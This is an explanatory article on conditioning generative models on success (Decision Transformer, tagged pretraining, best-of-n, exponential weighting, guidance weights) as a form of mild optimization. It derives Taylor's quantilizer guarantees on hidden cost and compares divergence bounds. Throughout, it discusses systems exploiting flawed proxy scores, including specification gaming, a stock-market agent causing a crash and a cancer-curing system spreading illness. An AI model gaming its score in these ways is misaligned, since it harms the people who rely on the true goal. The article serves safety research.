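# Conditioning on success as a way to control how hard an AI system optimizes

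## Acting by predicting successful behavior

Conditioning on success is a way to get useful action from a model that only makes predictions. Engineers train the model on records of past behavior, each labeled with its outcome. To make the system act, they tell the model to assume a good outcome and predict the behavior that led to it, and the system then carries out that behavior. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, treats imitating past behavior that succeeded as a single principle that goes by many names in different parts of machine learning.

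The method comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a numerical reward. Conventional reinforcement learning pushes a system toward whatever behavior has the highest expected reward. With conditioning, the operator instead chooses how good an outcome the model should assume. A fairly good outcome yields behavior close to what the records ordinarily contain, while an outstanding one yields behavior that is rare in them. This choice interests AI safety researchers, who have long worried that a capable system will push a badly chosen score to an extreme. The operator might be able to avoid this by setting the assumed outcome just high enough to improve on ordinary behavior.

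### Training and running a return-conditioned model

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, built the best-known example. They started from fixed logs of past play, for instance of the Atari game Breakout. One complete run of behavior is a trajectory: a situation on the screen, the action the player took, the points that followed, the next situation, and so on to the end. The sum of the points is the run's total score, or return. Chen and colleagues went back through every run and wrote beside each step the points still to come, a number they call the return-to-go:

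R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

Here rₜ is the reward at step t and T is the last step. A three-step run with rewards of 1, 0 and 3 gets the labels 4, 3 and 3.

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, is then trained to predict the player's next action from the most recent steps and their labels. Training adjusts each prediction toward the action in the log and doesn't reward the model for playing well. Bad runs are as useful as good ones, because the model learns from them what play looks like when few points are still to come.

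When the model plays the game itself, nobody knows how many points are still to come, so the operator enters the number they want. If they request 90, the model predicts the action of a player who goes on to score 90 more points, and the program carries it out. If the game then awards 10 points, the program lowers the request to 80 before the next prediction, so the label still means the points yet to come, as it did in training. This repeats until the game ends.

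A return-conditioned model is any model that predicts actions from the past and a requested total score, so it need not be a transformer. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, reports that a much smaller and simpler network by Emmons and colleagues matched the Decision Transformer on most of a standard set of simulated robot tasks, which suggests that performance depends mostly on conditioning on the requested score. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the ideal as one trained model that contains a family of policies (rules for choosing actions), where the requested score determines which policy is used.

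An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how much simply requesting success can improve a model's performance. To earn a reward in a small grid world, an agent must pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room and reach a door in the next. The training log held 10,000 runs of random movement, which succeeds 3.1% of the time. A model that imitated the log without outcome labels succeeded in 1.6% of its attempts. The Decision Transformer, trained on the same log and asked for success, succeeded in 94.6%, while Conservative Q-Learning, a leading conventional method, succeeded in 13.3%. The request made the model behave like the successful random runs in the log, which contained no expert demonstrations.

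### The same method with text, and with robots

For a language model, a trajectory is a text and each action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) wanted to train a model on toxic text without making it inclined to write such text. They split their training documents into sentences and used an automatic classifier to rate how toxic each sentence was. They put a tag before each sentence, "good" if its toxicity was low enough to meet a threshold and "bad" if it was not, and trained a small model of 124 million parameters on the tagged text. To generate text, they gave the model the "good" tag and let it continue. The average toxicity score of its output was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on the same kind of text without tags. They did the same with Python code, using an automatic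 style checker to rate each line.

Korbak and colleagues graded the output with the same classifier that had assigned the tags. The figures therefore show that the model produces text this classifier rates as clean, but not whether people would find the text equally inoffensive.

Why a tag can have so large an effect is easiest to see from the arithmetic of prediction. Write R for the outcome, whether a tag or a total score. Then

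P(next action | past) = Σ_R P(next action | past, R) × P(R | past)

An ordinary prediction is an average over all the run's possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each looks so far. Naming an outcome replaces that average with the prediction for that outcome alone. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain the effect with a model trained on a mixture of Wikipedia and Reddit. The model has to infer from the preceding text which of the two it is continuing, and a few Reddit-like sentences can lead it to continue the text as Reddit. If someone supplies the source, the model no longer has to infer it. They extended the two tags used by Korbak and colleagues to a vocabulary of 844 features of the upcoming text.

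Developers now often reach the same target by filtering. They have a language model write many answers, keep those that were correct or that people rated highly, and train the model further on them. Russo counts this as success conditioning too, since the retrained model approximates the original model's behavior given success, and notes that it is now a core part of how companies train language models after the initial training. *Quark* (2022) describes a method between filtering and tagging. It sorts a model's own outputs into bands by reward, gives each band a tag, and generates new text using the highest band's tag.

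In a recent example from robotics, the company Physical Intelligence trained a robot model with a yes-or-no label on each action, recording whether the action did better than a second network had expected. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) report in *π*0.6* that their full procedure more than doubled the rate of work and roughly halved the failures on some of the hardest tasks, including folding laundry and making espresso. These are the company's own measurements, and the procedure also included fresh practice and human corrections, so the gains can't be attributed to the label alone.

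### Scores, exploits and hidden costs

In all of these cases, someone has to supply the number that counts as success. Suppose a courier company ranks its drivers by how many parcels they scan as delivered in a shift, and has records of 1,000 shifts. When no outcome is requested, a model trained on these records produces mostly ordinary shifts of around 100 parcels. This unconditioned behavior is the *base distribution*. The number of scans is the *proxy score*, the measured number used to rank trajectories. The *true value* is what the company wants, which is for parcels to reach customers.

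On most shifts the two numbers differ by a parcel or so. But one driver parks behind a warehouse, scans every parcel in the van and goes home, having recorded 300 scans but delivered 10 parcels. Behavior with a high proxy score and a low true value is an *exploit*. Its *hidden cost* is the amount by which the proxy score exceeds the true value, here 290 parcels. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people select for it.

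### Why anyone would want to optimize a little

A designer who distrusts the proxy score could ignore it and have the model imitate examples, but the model would then do only about as well as those examples. Amin and colleagues say they went beyond imitation because a robot that copies demonstrations can at best match them. The essay *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* describes the same limit in games, where a model trained on human play and given no requested score would reproduce typical human play. In the key-and-door experiment, the examples were random, so imitating them was useless.

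At the other extreme, maximizing the score exposes its flaws. The essay gives the example of adjusting an image until a trained image classifier's "cat" output is as high as possible. This produces a jumble of fur, ears and whiskers that no person would accept as a cat. A generative model, which produces new samples resembling its training data, gives a normal-looking cat when asked for an image with the caption "cat". The classifier may be adequate for ordinary photographs, but the search moves beyond them to images on which the classifier's output is high for the wrong reasons.

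According to the essay, another reason to stay close to recorded behavior is that human records reflect preferences that nobody wrote into the score. If no one in the records ever knocks over a vase, a model trained on them is unlikely to do so, even if the score has no penalty for it. The essay offers this as a sketch of an argument and calls for experiments to test it. Chen and colleagues make a related conjecture about reinforcement learning. Conventional methods learn an estimate of future reward and then optimize against it, which can exploit errors in the estimate. The Decision Transformer has no such estimate to optimize, and they suspect that this is why it does well without the extra safeguards other methods need. Avoiding errors in a learned estimate doesn't correct errors in the recorded score, which a return-conditioned model learns from like any other model.

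A single number can describe where a model's behavior falls on the continuous range between imitation and maximization. The *success condition* is the event the operator tells the model to assume, for example "at least 140 scans". The *selected fraction*, q, is the share of the base distribution that meets this condition. At q = 1, every shift meets the condition, so the model imitates. As q approaches zero, only the highest-scoring behavior in the base distribution remains.

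The courier company is an example of what can happen in between. Suppose its 50 highest-scoring shifts are the fraudulent one and 49 fast, honest ones that delivered about 145 parcels each. Suppose also that the model reproduces whichever group of shifts the condition selects.

| Success condition | q | Share of shifts that are fraudulent | Average parcels delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | about 100 |
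| Among the top 50 shifts | 0.05 | 1 in 50 | about 142 |
| The top shift only | 0.001 | all | 10 |

The middle row is best only because the records contain just one driver who cheats. If 40 of the thousand shifts were fraudulent, they would make up four fifths of the top 50, and the average at q = 0.05 would fall to 37 parcels, far below an ordinary day's work.

Chen and colleagues ran a real version of the comparison by training plain imitators on only the top part of each log, ranked by total score, and varying how much they kept. Across eight combinations of simulated robot and log, on a scale where 100 is expert performance, the average rose from 39.5 with the whole log to 49.4 with the top 40%, 52.7 with the top 25% and 56.7 with the top 10%, the smallest fraction they tried. The simulator's score measured exactly what the experimenters wanted, so there was no gap between proxy score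 and true value to exploit. The experiment could therefore show the gains from a small q but not the dangers.

The Decision Transformer's Atari results show a practical limit of selecting by filtering. On a scale where a professional player scores 100, a Breakout imitator trained on the top 10% of the data scored 28.5, while one trained on all of it scored 138.9. The logs were small, so filtering left too little to learn from. The Decision Transformer learned from all the data, selected for success afterward through the score specified in its input, and reached 267.5. Conditioning a model on a rare outcome therefore differs in practice from discarding common ones, even where the two methods would give the same result with unlimited data.

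A middle value of q might produce *mild optimization*, which improves on ordinary behavior without searching for the highest-scoring behavior possible. The essay on generative modeling favors building a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the top fraction of a base distribution, by requesting a score at, say, the 95th percentile of those seen so far. Engineers who use return-conditioned models mostly have other aims. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), they generally set the first request above the highest theoretically possible score to get the best play they can. Korbak and colleagues tried several thresholds and chose one by comparing how toxic the output was and how close it was to a stronger model's output.

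Choosing q by its results works as long as the results are measured correctly. An operator with a flawed score sees 300 scans but not how many parcels were delivered, so a smaller q will look better just when it starts to do harm. To stop earlier, the operator needs a reason to think moderate values of q are safe that can be stated in advance and checked, and that doesn't depend on the score being right.

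## Why asking for the top fraction gives a quantilizer

Jessica Taylor worked out a reason of this kind in 2015 as part of the original design of the quantilizer, several years before Chen and colleagues built the Decision Transformer. She was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

### Taylor's design

Taylor began with the expected utility maximizer, a common model of an ideal agent, which always takes the action with the highest expected score. She objected that a score usually leaves out some of what the operators care about. MIRI's *New paper* gives her example of an agent that is told to win money on the stock market and disregards whether it causes a crash. A more capable agent can find more solutions with side effects like this, and more harmful ones.

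A quantilizer instead picks at random from the top fraction q of its base distribution, which might be the actions a person could take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. For a 0.1-quantilizer, this is the top tenth by probability, not by number of actions, so a common action takes up more of that tenth than a rare one.

The base distribution can make up for omissions in the score, as with the vase that nobody in the records knocks over. MIRI gives the example of a system meant to cure cancer, which could lower cancer rates by spreading another fatal illness. People almost never act on such a plan, so a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it even if a badly written score ranks it highly.

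An older proposal, satisficing, has the agent accept any action whose score reaches a fixed threshold. The usual objection is that building a maximizer and letting it take over is a very effective way to reach the threshold. A quantilizer can avoid this problem because people rarely hand decisions to a maximizer.

LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build. But *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) calls sampling from a suitably conditioned generative model a natural way to build one. A commenter on the essay adds that the problem becomes trivial if the training data include scores. Ordinary internet text has no scores, so someone has to add them.

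### The derivation

Write D(τ) for the probability of a trajectory τ under the base distribution and U(τ) for its proxy score. Let S be the success condition "a score of at least M", with M set so that a share q of the base distribution meets it. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new information, gives

P(τ | S) = P(S | τ) × D(τ) / P(S)

A finished trajectory either meets the condition or doesn't, so P(S | τ) is 1 or 0. The probability of meeting the condition, P(S), is q by definition. Therefore

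P(τ | S) = D(τ) / q if U(τ) ≥ M, and 0 otherwise.

Conditioning keeps the trajectories that score at least M, drops the rest, and divides the probabilities of those it keeps by q so that they add up to one. A quantilizer chooses in the same way. In the courier company's records, each of the 1,000 shifts has a probability of 1/1,000. Asking for the top 50 raises the probability of each of those shifts to 1/50 and lowers that of the other 950 to zero.

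Tied scores complicate this slightly. Suppose the 49 fast, honest shifts all recorded 145 scans and the operator wants the top 1%, which is ten shifts. No threshold separates nine of the 49 from the rest, and "at least 145 scans" selects all 50 shifts, which gives a 0.05-quantilizer. Every threshold produces an exact quantilizer for some q, but not always for the q the operator wanted. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) handles ties in its definition by ordering them arbitrarily and giving the last action included only the probability that is left over.

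The formula also gives the two extremes described earlier. At q = 1 it leaves D unchanged, and as q approaches zero it keeps only the highest-scoring trajectory to which D gives any probability. If D is made up of 1,000 recorded shifts, that trajectory is the best recorded shift, even if a better one is possible. But a language model gives at least a tiny probability to practically every text, so a very small q comes close to a search over everything it could write.

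### The limit on hidden cost

The *probability ratio* of a trajectory is how many times likelier it is after conditioning than under the base distribution. The formula makes it 1/q for every trajectory that meets the condition and 0 for every other, so it never exceeds 1/q. Write Q for the conditioned distribution and c(τ) for the hidden cost, and suppose for now that hidden cost is never negative. Then the average hidden cost after conditioning is

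E_Q[c] = Σ Q(τ) c(τ) ≤ Σ (D(τ) / q) c(τ) = E_D[c] / q

On average, a 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most 10 times as much hidden harm as ordinary behavior, and a 0.01-quantilizer does at most 100 times as much.

This limit depends only on q, which the operator sets, and on the average hidden cost of ordinary behavior, which the operator can try to measure before conditioning. It is the same whichever trajectories are exploits and however the score goes wrong. The courier company could count the parcels that customers report missing. The fraudulent shift hides 290 parcels, so if the honest shifts hide none, the average over 1,000 shifts is 0.29. At q = 0.05 the limit is 0.29 / 0.05, or 5.8 parcels a shift. The actual average in the selected group is also 5.8, or 290 parcels over 50 shifts, because the group includes the only shift with a hidden cost. If the dishonest driver had recorded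 an unremarkable number of scans, the condition would have excluded that shift and the average would have been zero.

The average is hard to measure when rare events account for most of it. If the company checked 100 random shifts, it would have about a 90% chance of missing the fraudulent one and concluding that ordinary shifts have no hidden cost.

### Why no other strategy guarantees more

A limit on hidden cost becomes a guarantee about performance once the proxy score enters the calculation. Carey writes the true value as the proxy score plus an unknown remainder and assumes that someone can vouch for the demonstrations: across the base distribution, the average hidden cost is at most some number k. The idea is that a good teacher may leave things out of the instructions but will then show them in the demonstrations. When hidden cost is never negative, the average true value of a quantilizer's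 behavior is at least

E_Q[U] − k / q

As q falls, the average score rises, but the amount to subtract also rises. The courier records show both effects if each of the 950 ordinary shifts had 100 recorded scans and k is 0.29.

| q | Average scans | Most that can be missing (k / q) | Guaranteed average deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102.4 | 0.29 | 102.1 |
| 0.2 | 112.0 | 1.45 | 110.6 |
| 0.05 | 148.1 | 5.8 | 142.3 |
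| 0.01 | 160.5 | 29 | 131.5 |
| 0.001 | 300 | 290 | 10 |

Average scans increase with each row of the table, but the guarantee is highest at q = 0.05. The company can calculate the guarantee without knowing that a driver cheated.

Taylor proved that no other strategy offers a better guarantee, and Carey restates the result. Any rival strategy raises some trajectory's probability the most, say by a factor of 20. Nobody knows where the hidden cost lies, so all of it might lie in that trajectory. The average cost would still be k under the base distribution but 20k under the rival, the same as the worst case for a 0.05-quantilizer. The rival could then be better only if its average score were higher. But if no trajectory may become more than 20 times likelier, the highest average score comes from making the top-scoring trajectories 20 times likelier until their probabilities add up to one, which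 is what the 0.05-quantilizer does. The theorem does not determine which q is best. If scores rise too little as q falls, the best choice is q = 1, which is plain imitation.

The same argument explains why a quantilizer chooses at random. A strategy that always picks one trajectory with a base probability of one in a million makes that trajectory a million times more likely, so its hidden harm could be as high as a million times k. Carey points out that the same problem affects a popular compromise, in which an agent takes the single action with the best weighted sum of score and resemblance to the demonstrations. If the possible actions form a continuum, each has a base probability of zero, and the possible harm has no limit.

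Altair (2023), in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, asks why the agent shouldn't also avoid the most extreme scores, for instance by sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles. Under Taylor's assumptions this makes things worse, because it gives up the best scores and spreads the same probability over 9% of the distribution instead of 10%, which raises the largest probability ratio from 10 to about 11. One reply to Altair is that cutting off the top can be right if the designer knows more, for example that the score becomes unreliable faster near the top. In the courier records, removing the highest-scoring shift would raise average deliveries at q = 0.05 from 142.3 to 145, but the company would first have to know that the problem was there.

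### When unmeasured value can be good as well as bad

So far the score could only overstate the true value, but it can also understate it. A driver in a hurry may deliver a few parcels without scanning them. Carey covers this by letting the true value exceed the score by up to some bonus b, which lowers the guarantee to

E_Q[U] − k / q − b(1 − q) / q

Even a small bonus can greatly lower the guarantee. If a driver might deliver up to five unscanned parcels a shift, the last term at q = 0.05 is 95 parcels, and the guarantee drops from 142.3 to 47.3. Imitation still guarantees 102.1, because the last term is zero at q = 1.

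The loss is so large because the company measured only a net average. Each of the 950 shifts outside the top 50 might have included five unscanned deliveries, and those 4,750 deliveries would have offset 4,750 more missing parcels among the top 50. A quantilizer would then keep the shifts with the missing parcels and discard the shifts whose extra deliveries had hidden the shortfall in the average. According to MIRI, Taylor showed a related weakness, which is that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low utility.

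If the bonus has no upper limit but no trajectory can have a hidden cost greater than L, the worst case is that every selected trajectory has the full cost L and large bonuses on other trajectories offset these costs in the average. A quantilizer with q below 1 can then guarantee only its average score minus L. Full optimization risks the same loss but has a higher score, so it guarantees more. Imitation guarantees the ordinary average score minus k. Carey proves that no strategy can guarantee more than a weighted average of what full optimization and imitation guarantee, so none can beat the better of the two. If a courier could never be short by more than 40 parcels, choosing the top shift would guarantee 260 deliveries, compared with 108.1 for the 0.05-quantilizer and 102.1 for imitation. If the shortfall could reach 290, the top shift would guarantee only 10 and imitation would be best.

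If hidden harms and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, only imitating the base distribution has any guarantee. Any other strategy makes at least one trajectory more likely than it was in the base distribution and another less likely. If the first had an enormous hidden harm and the second had a hidden benefit just large enough to offset it on average under the base distribution, the strategy would be harmful on average because it shifts probability from the benefit to the harm.

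Whether Taylor's guarantee applies to a task therefore depends on what the score leaves out. It applies most directly where the score captures everything good about a trajectory and misses only harms. The proof needs a limit only on the average hidden cost, although another comment on Jermyn's essay says that the guarantee disappears unless the hidden cost of each action has an upper limit. Jermyn replied to the comment by doubting that useful limits on the cost exist, and that objection is harder to answer. A trajectory with a probability of one in a billion and a hidden cost of a trillion adds 1,000 to the average, and an audit of ordinary behavior is unlikely to find it.

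### What an exact match requires

The derivation assumes a perfect predictor. As Carey notes, the guarantee covers the exact distribution, not a trained model's approximation of it. If the courier model, asked for the top 5%, produced fraudulent shifts 4% of the time instead of the correct 2%, the average hidden cost would be 11.6 parcels, twice the guaranteed maximum. In the experiments, trained quantilizers did best on a task for which the theory offers no guarantee.

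Errors in the base distribution also matter, because the limit is relative to the model's own unconditioned behavior, not to the behavior of the people it learned from. If the model gives some probability to an exploit that no person would attempt, conditioning can multiply that probability by 1/q. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines a closely related method that trains a system for reward but penalizes it for departing from an approximation of trusted behavior. It offers an explanation of why we should expect unusual behavior with high proxy reward and low real reward even when the overall departure is only moderate.

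The success condition also has to be a threshold, such as a score in the top 5%. Requesting the 95th-percentile score, as *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* suggests, gives only an approximate quantilizer, because it selects trajectories with exactly that score and excludes better ones. If one trajectory in 500 has that score, the request makes each such trajectory 500 times more likely, while a top-5% quantilizer would make it 20 times more likely. An operator can get an exact match by training the model on a yes-or-no label for the top 5% and requesting "yes". Alternatively, the operator can draw a score at random from the top 5% of recorded scores before each run and request that score. Averaged over many runs, the trajectories then follow the quantilizer's distribution.

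Finally, q has to apply to the trajectory as a whole. A model that produces one action at a time can still satisfy this, provided that every prediction assumes the same final success. For text,

P(τ | S) = P(first token | S) × P(second token | first token, S) × …

and the product is the probability of the whole text given success. Russo shows that the match holds when each action fully determines what comes next, as it does in text generation. Where chance plays a part, successful runs also contain lucky events that a model can't reproduce by copying the actions.

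If an agent instead selects afresh at every step, picking from the top tenth of possible actions ten times in a row, each choice can become 10 times likelier and the whole sequence 10 billion times likelier. One reply to Altair makes the same point, that taking a hundred 99th-percentile actions in a row doesn't produce a 99th-percentile policy. Taylor's guarantee no longer applies to the result.

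Repeated use has the same effect even when each run is a proper quantilizer. If the courier company uses the 0.05-quantilizer every day for five days, a particular week of shifts can become 20⁵, or 3.2 million, times likelier. The hidden cost of the week still rises at most 20-fold if it is the sum of the daily costs. The larger number matters for harm that only a combination of days can cause, such as a street that receives no medicine all week. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in settings that include repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) adapts the design to problems with many steps by choosing a whole policy at once and replacing the unknown cost with an unknown penalty that has more structure.

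## Other ways to set the strength, and what each one limits

Asking for the top fraction is only one way to tell a model to assume success. In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Sam Marks lists three things that "condition on high reward" could mean. The operator can request a fixed score that is good enough, such as 100 points, or a percentile of the scores seen so far, such as the 95th. The operator can also multiply the probability of each trajectory by the exponential of its score, which favors higher scores more and more strongly. Marks compares the fixed score to a satisficer and the percentile to a quantilizer. Exponential weighting makes him more nervous, because behavior with a very high score can become likely even if it is rare in the training data.

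These methods all start from the same base distribution and make some trajectories more likely and others less likely. They differ in how much they can raise the probability of any one trajectory, and therefore of an exploit.

### Requesting an exact score

The strength of a request for a fixed score depends on how common that score is, as with the 95th-percentile request. In the courier company's records, a request for exactly 145 scans selects 49 of the 1,000 shifts and makes each about 20 times as likely. A request for exactly 300 selects one shift and makes it 1,000 times as likely. An operator who doesn't know how common a score is can't tell how strong a request for it is.

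An exact request can also protect against an exploit nobody has noticed. The request for 145 scans leaves out the fraudulent shift, but only because that shift has an extreme score. A shift in which the driver faked only 145 scans would still be included.

A commenter on Marks's essay points out that a system with control over its own score could reliably hit any requested number, while honest work might come in too high or too low. By Bayes' rule, requesting a score multiplies the probability of each behavior by the chance that the behavior produces that score, divided by how common the score is overall. Suppose a fast, honest driver records exactly 145 scans on one shift in five, and a cheat can record 145 every time. Requesting 145 then makes cheating five times as likely, relative to honest work, as it was before. If the honest driver records between 140 and 150 scans on four shifts in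 five, requesting that range reduces the factor to 1.25. Marks replies that the model imitates past runs that got the requested score and doesn't try to secure the score by any available means. This is true of an accurate predictor, so cheating that was very rare in the base distribution remains fairly rare.

### Taking the best of several attempts

An operator can also select for success without training the model on scores at all. In best-of-n sampling, an ordinary model produces n complete answers, a scoring program ranks them, and the operator uses the highest-scoring one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, describe it as a simple and popular method that works well for language models. They give the probability of each answer τ, assuming no tied scores, as

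P(τ is chosen) = F(τ)ⁿ − F⁻(τ)ⁿ

Here F(τ) is the share of the base distribution that scores no higher than τ, and F⁻(τ) is the share that scores lower. For τ to be chosen, all n answers must score no higher than τ, and they can't all score lower.

An answer can be selected only if it is one of the n that the model produced, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. The largest probability ratio is therefore at most n, and Taylor's limit on hidden cost applies with n in place of 1/q.

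Best-of-100 selects less strongly than a top-1% condition, although the largest ratio is 100 for both. All 100 answers fall outside the top 1% about 37% of the time. With continuous scores, the best of the 100 is at the 99.0th percentile on average, compared with the 99.5th for an answer from the top-1% condition. This fits Taylor's theorem that no strategy with the same largest ratio has a higher average score than a quantilizer.

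Best-of-n avoids the errors of a model that has to learn what success looks like, because the operator runs the original model and discards all but the best answer. If the answers are independent, the ratio limit holds exactly relative to that model. The method needs n runs for each answer it returns, and the operator must score the answers before anyone acts on them, which is easier for an essay than for a day of deliveries.

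### Weighting by the exponential of the score

Exponential weighting replaces the base distribution D with

Q(τ) = D(τ) × exp(βU(τ)) / Z

where U is the proxy score, β sets the strength and Z is the average of exp(βU) over the base distribution. At β = 0 the model imitates, and as β increases, the highest scores dominate.

A return-conditioned model can do this without retraining. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained a single model on 41 Atari games using logs that ranged from beginner to expert play. Before each action, the model predicts how likely each possible future score is. The program multiplies each of these probabilities by

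exp(10 × (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low))

where R is the future score and R_low and R_high are the limits of the allowed range. It then draws a score from the reweighted distribution and has the model predict the action that goes with it. Lee and colleagues report that the model reached 126% of human performance, averaged over the middle half of the games, compared with 101% for the training data.

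Because the scores have a fixed range, the largest weight is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the smallest, so no action can become more than about 22,000 times likelier at a single step. The limit for a whole game is far higher, because the program selects again before every action. Without a fixed range, even a single step has no such limit. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, notes that most reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers, have unbounded outputs by construction.

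Exponential weighting depends on the size of the scores, while the top fraction and best-of-n depend only on their order. If every score doubled, the top 5% would contain the same trajectories, but the exponential weights would be squared. The scale matters a great deal when one formula is used for many tasks. In a game whose scores cover only a fifth of Lee and colleagues' range, the largest weight is only about seven times the smallest. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) replaces the shared formula with a curve calculated from each game's data.

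In the courier records, sensitivity to size gives the exploit more weight. Setting β to about 0.0286 gives the same average of 148.1 scans as the top-5% condition, so an operator who saw only average scans couldn't tell the two methods apart. But the fraudulent shift makes up 21% of the distribution instead of 2%, and average deliveries fall from 142 to 86. With its 300 scans, that shift gets more weight than all 49 fast, honest shifts combined.

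### Turning up the condition with a guidance weight

Some models have a separate control for how strongly they respond to a condition. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, use this control with diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it in small steps into an output, here a robot's action. At each step the network calculates one refinement with the success label and one without. The program starts from the refinement without the label and adds w times the difference between the two. In the ideal case, the resulting distribution is

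Q(a) ∝ D(a) × P(success | a)ʷ

for each possible action a. A guidance weight of w = 0 gives imitation, w = 1 gives ordinary conditioning, and larger values favor likely successes more strongly. If q is the overall chance of success, it follows from the formula that for w of at least 1 no action can become more than 1/qʷ times likelier. At q = 0.05, this limit is 20 for w = 1 and 8,000 for w = 3.

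Frans and colleagues tested guidance on 24 simulated tasks in which a robot had to reach a goal. Performance generally improved as w increased, though it fell on a few tasks. In the largest point-robot maze, the success rate rose from 4% at w = 1 to 30% at w = 3.

If the action alone determines whether the condition holds, P(success | a) is either 0 or 1, so raising it to a power changes nothing and, in theory, w has no effect beyond ordinary conditioning. Frans and colleagues note this about a yes-or-no condition in another set of experiments, but they found that varying w could still improve performance. The trained network therefore doesn't follow the ideal formula exactly, and an operator can't rely on the formula to give the actual probability ratio.

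### Two measures of the overall change

So far, the comparison has used the largest probability ratio. Researchers more often describe how far a new distribution Q is from the base distribution D with an average over trajectories. The most common is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(Q‖D) = Σ Q(τ) log(Q(τ) / D(τ))

This is the average logarithm of the probability ratio, taken over the behavior the system now produces. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The chi-squared divergence is

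χ²(Q‖D) = Σ D(τ) (Q(τ)/D(τ) − 1)²

which equals the average of the ratio itself over the new behavior, minus 1. Both are zero when the distributions are identical. Because the logarithm grows slowly, a very large ratio adds much less to KL than to chi-squared.

A limit on the largest ratio also limits both averages. If no ratio exceeds 100, KL can't exceed log 100, or about 4.6 nats, and chi-squared can't exceed 99. A limit on either average doesn't limit the largest ratio, since a low average can include a few very large ratios.

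| Method | Probability ratio of a trajectory | Largest ratio | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top fraction q | 1/q if selected, otherwise 0 | 1/q | log(1/q) | 1/q − 1 |
| One exact score, shared by a fraction p of the base distribution | 1/p if selected, otherwise 0 | 1/p | log(1/p) | 1/p − 1 |
| Best of n, with continuous scores | n × uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the share of the base distribution that scores lower | n | log n − (n − 1)/n | (n − 1)² / (2n − 1) |
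| Exponential weighting | exp(βU) / Z | No fixed limit if scores are unbounded | β × (average score under Q) − log Z | Depends on the scores |
| Guidance weight w ≥ 1, for one action | P(success)ʷ divided by its average | At most 1/qʷ | Depends on the success probabilities | Depends on the success probabilities |

Conditioning on the top 1% and taking the best of 100 samples can each raise an output's probability by at most a factor of 100. Best-of-100 selects less strongly, with a KL divergence of 3.6 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about 49, compared with 4.6 nats and 99 for the top-1% condition.

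Beirami and colleagues show that the KL formula for best-of-n, which many papers have treated as exact, is only an upper bound when the number of possible answers is finite. In their example, a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. At most, best-of-n always gives the better answer, so its KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.4 nats at n = 10 and keeps growing with n. It is nearly correct when n is small enough that the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice, which is often the case for long texts but not for multiple-choice answers.

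### How a small KL can hide a large risk

We can compare what the three measures allow using a hypothetical exploit with a base probability of one in a million. Conditioning on the top 1% makes the exploit at most 100 times likelier, which raises its probability to at most 0.01%. The conditioned distribution has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the base distribution.

Now consider a system that uses the exploit with probability p and otherwise behaves exactly like the base distribution. Its KL is

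p log(p / 0.000001) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / 0.999999)

Setting this equal to 4.6 and solving for p gives about 38%. This system has the same KL as the top-1% condition but can use the exploit about 3,800 times as often. A limit on chi-squared would rule it out, because its chi-squared is about 145,000, compared with 99 for the top-1% condition.

The table below shows the highest probability the exploit can have if one measure is capped at its value under the top-1% condition and nothing else constrains the system.

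| Base probability of the exploit | Largest ratio of 100 | Chi-squared of 99 | KL of 4.6 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 38% |
| One in ten billion | 0.000001% | 0.01% | 22% |

When the exploit becomes 10,000 times rarer, the limit falls by a factor of 10,000 under a fixed ratio and by a factor of 100 under chi-squared, but by less than half under KL. Russo proves more generally that, for an action with a very small base probability δ, the highest possible probability shrinks in proportion to √δ under a fixed chi-squared budget, but only in proportion to 1/log(1/δ) under a fixed KL budget. KL therefore gives little protection against an exploit that is almost absent from ordinary behavior, even though the exploit's rarity is the main reason for staying close to ordinary behavior.

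The measures also lead to different limits on average hidden cost. The largest ratio needs only the base average, as in Taylor's guarantee. Chi-squared also needs the variance of the hidden cost c, a measure of how widely it varies across ordinary behavior:

E_Q[c] ≤ E_D[c] + √(χ²(Q‖D) × Var_D(c))

For the courier company at q = 0.05, the ratio limits the average shortfall to 5.8 parcels a shift, and the chi-squared formula limits it to about 40. If the company knew only that the KL was the same as for the top-5% condition, 53% of shifts could be fraudulent and the average shortfall could be 155 parcels a shift. KL gives a general limit only if extreme hidden costs are rare enough, so the limit can fail when errors are heavy-tailed.

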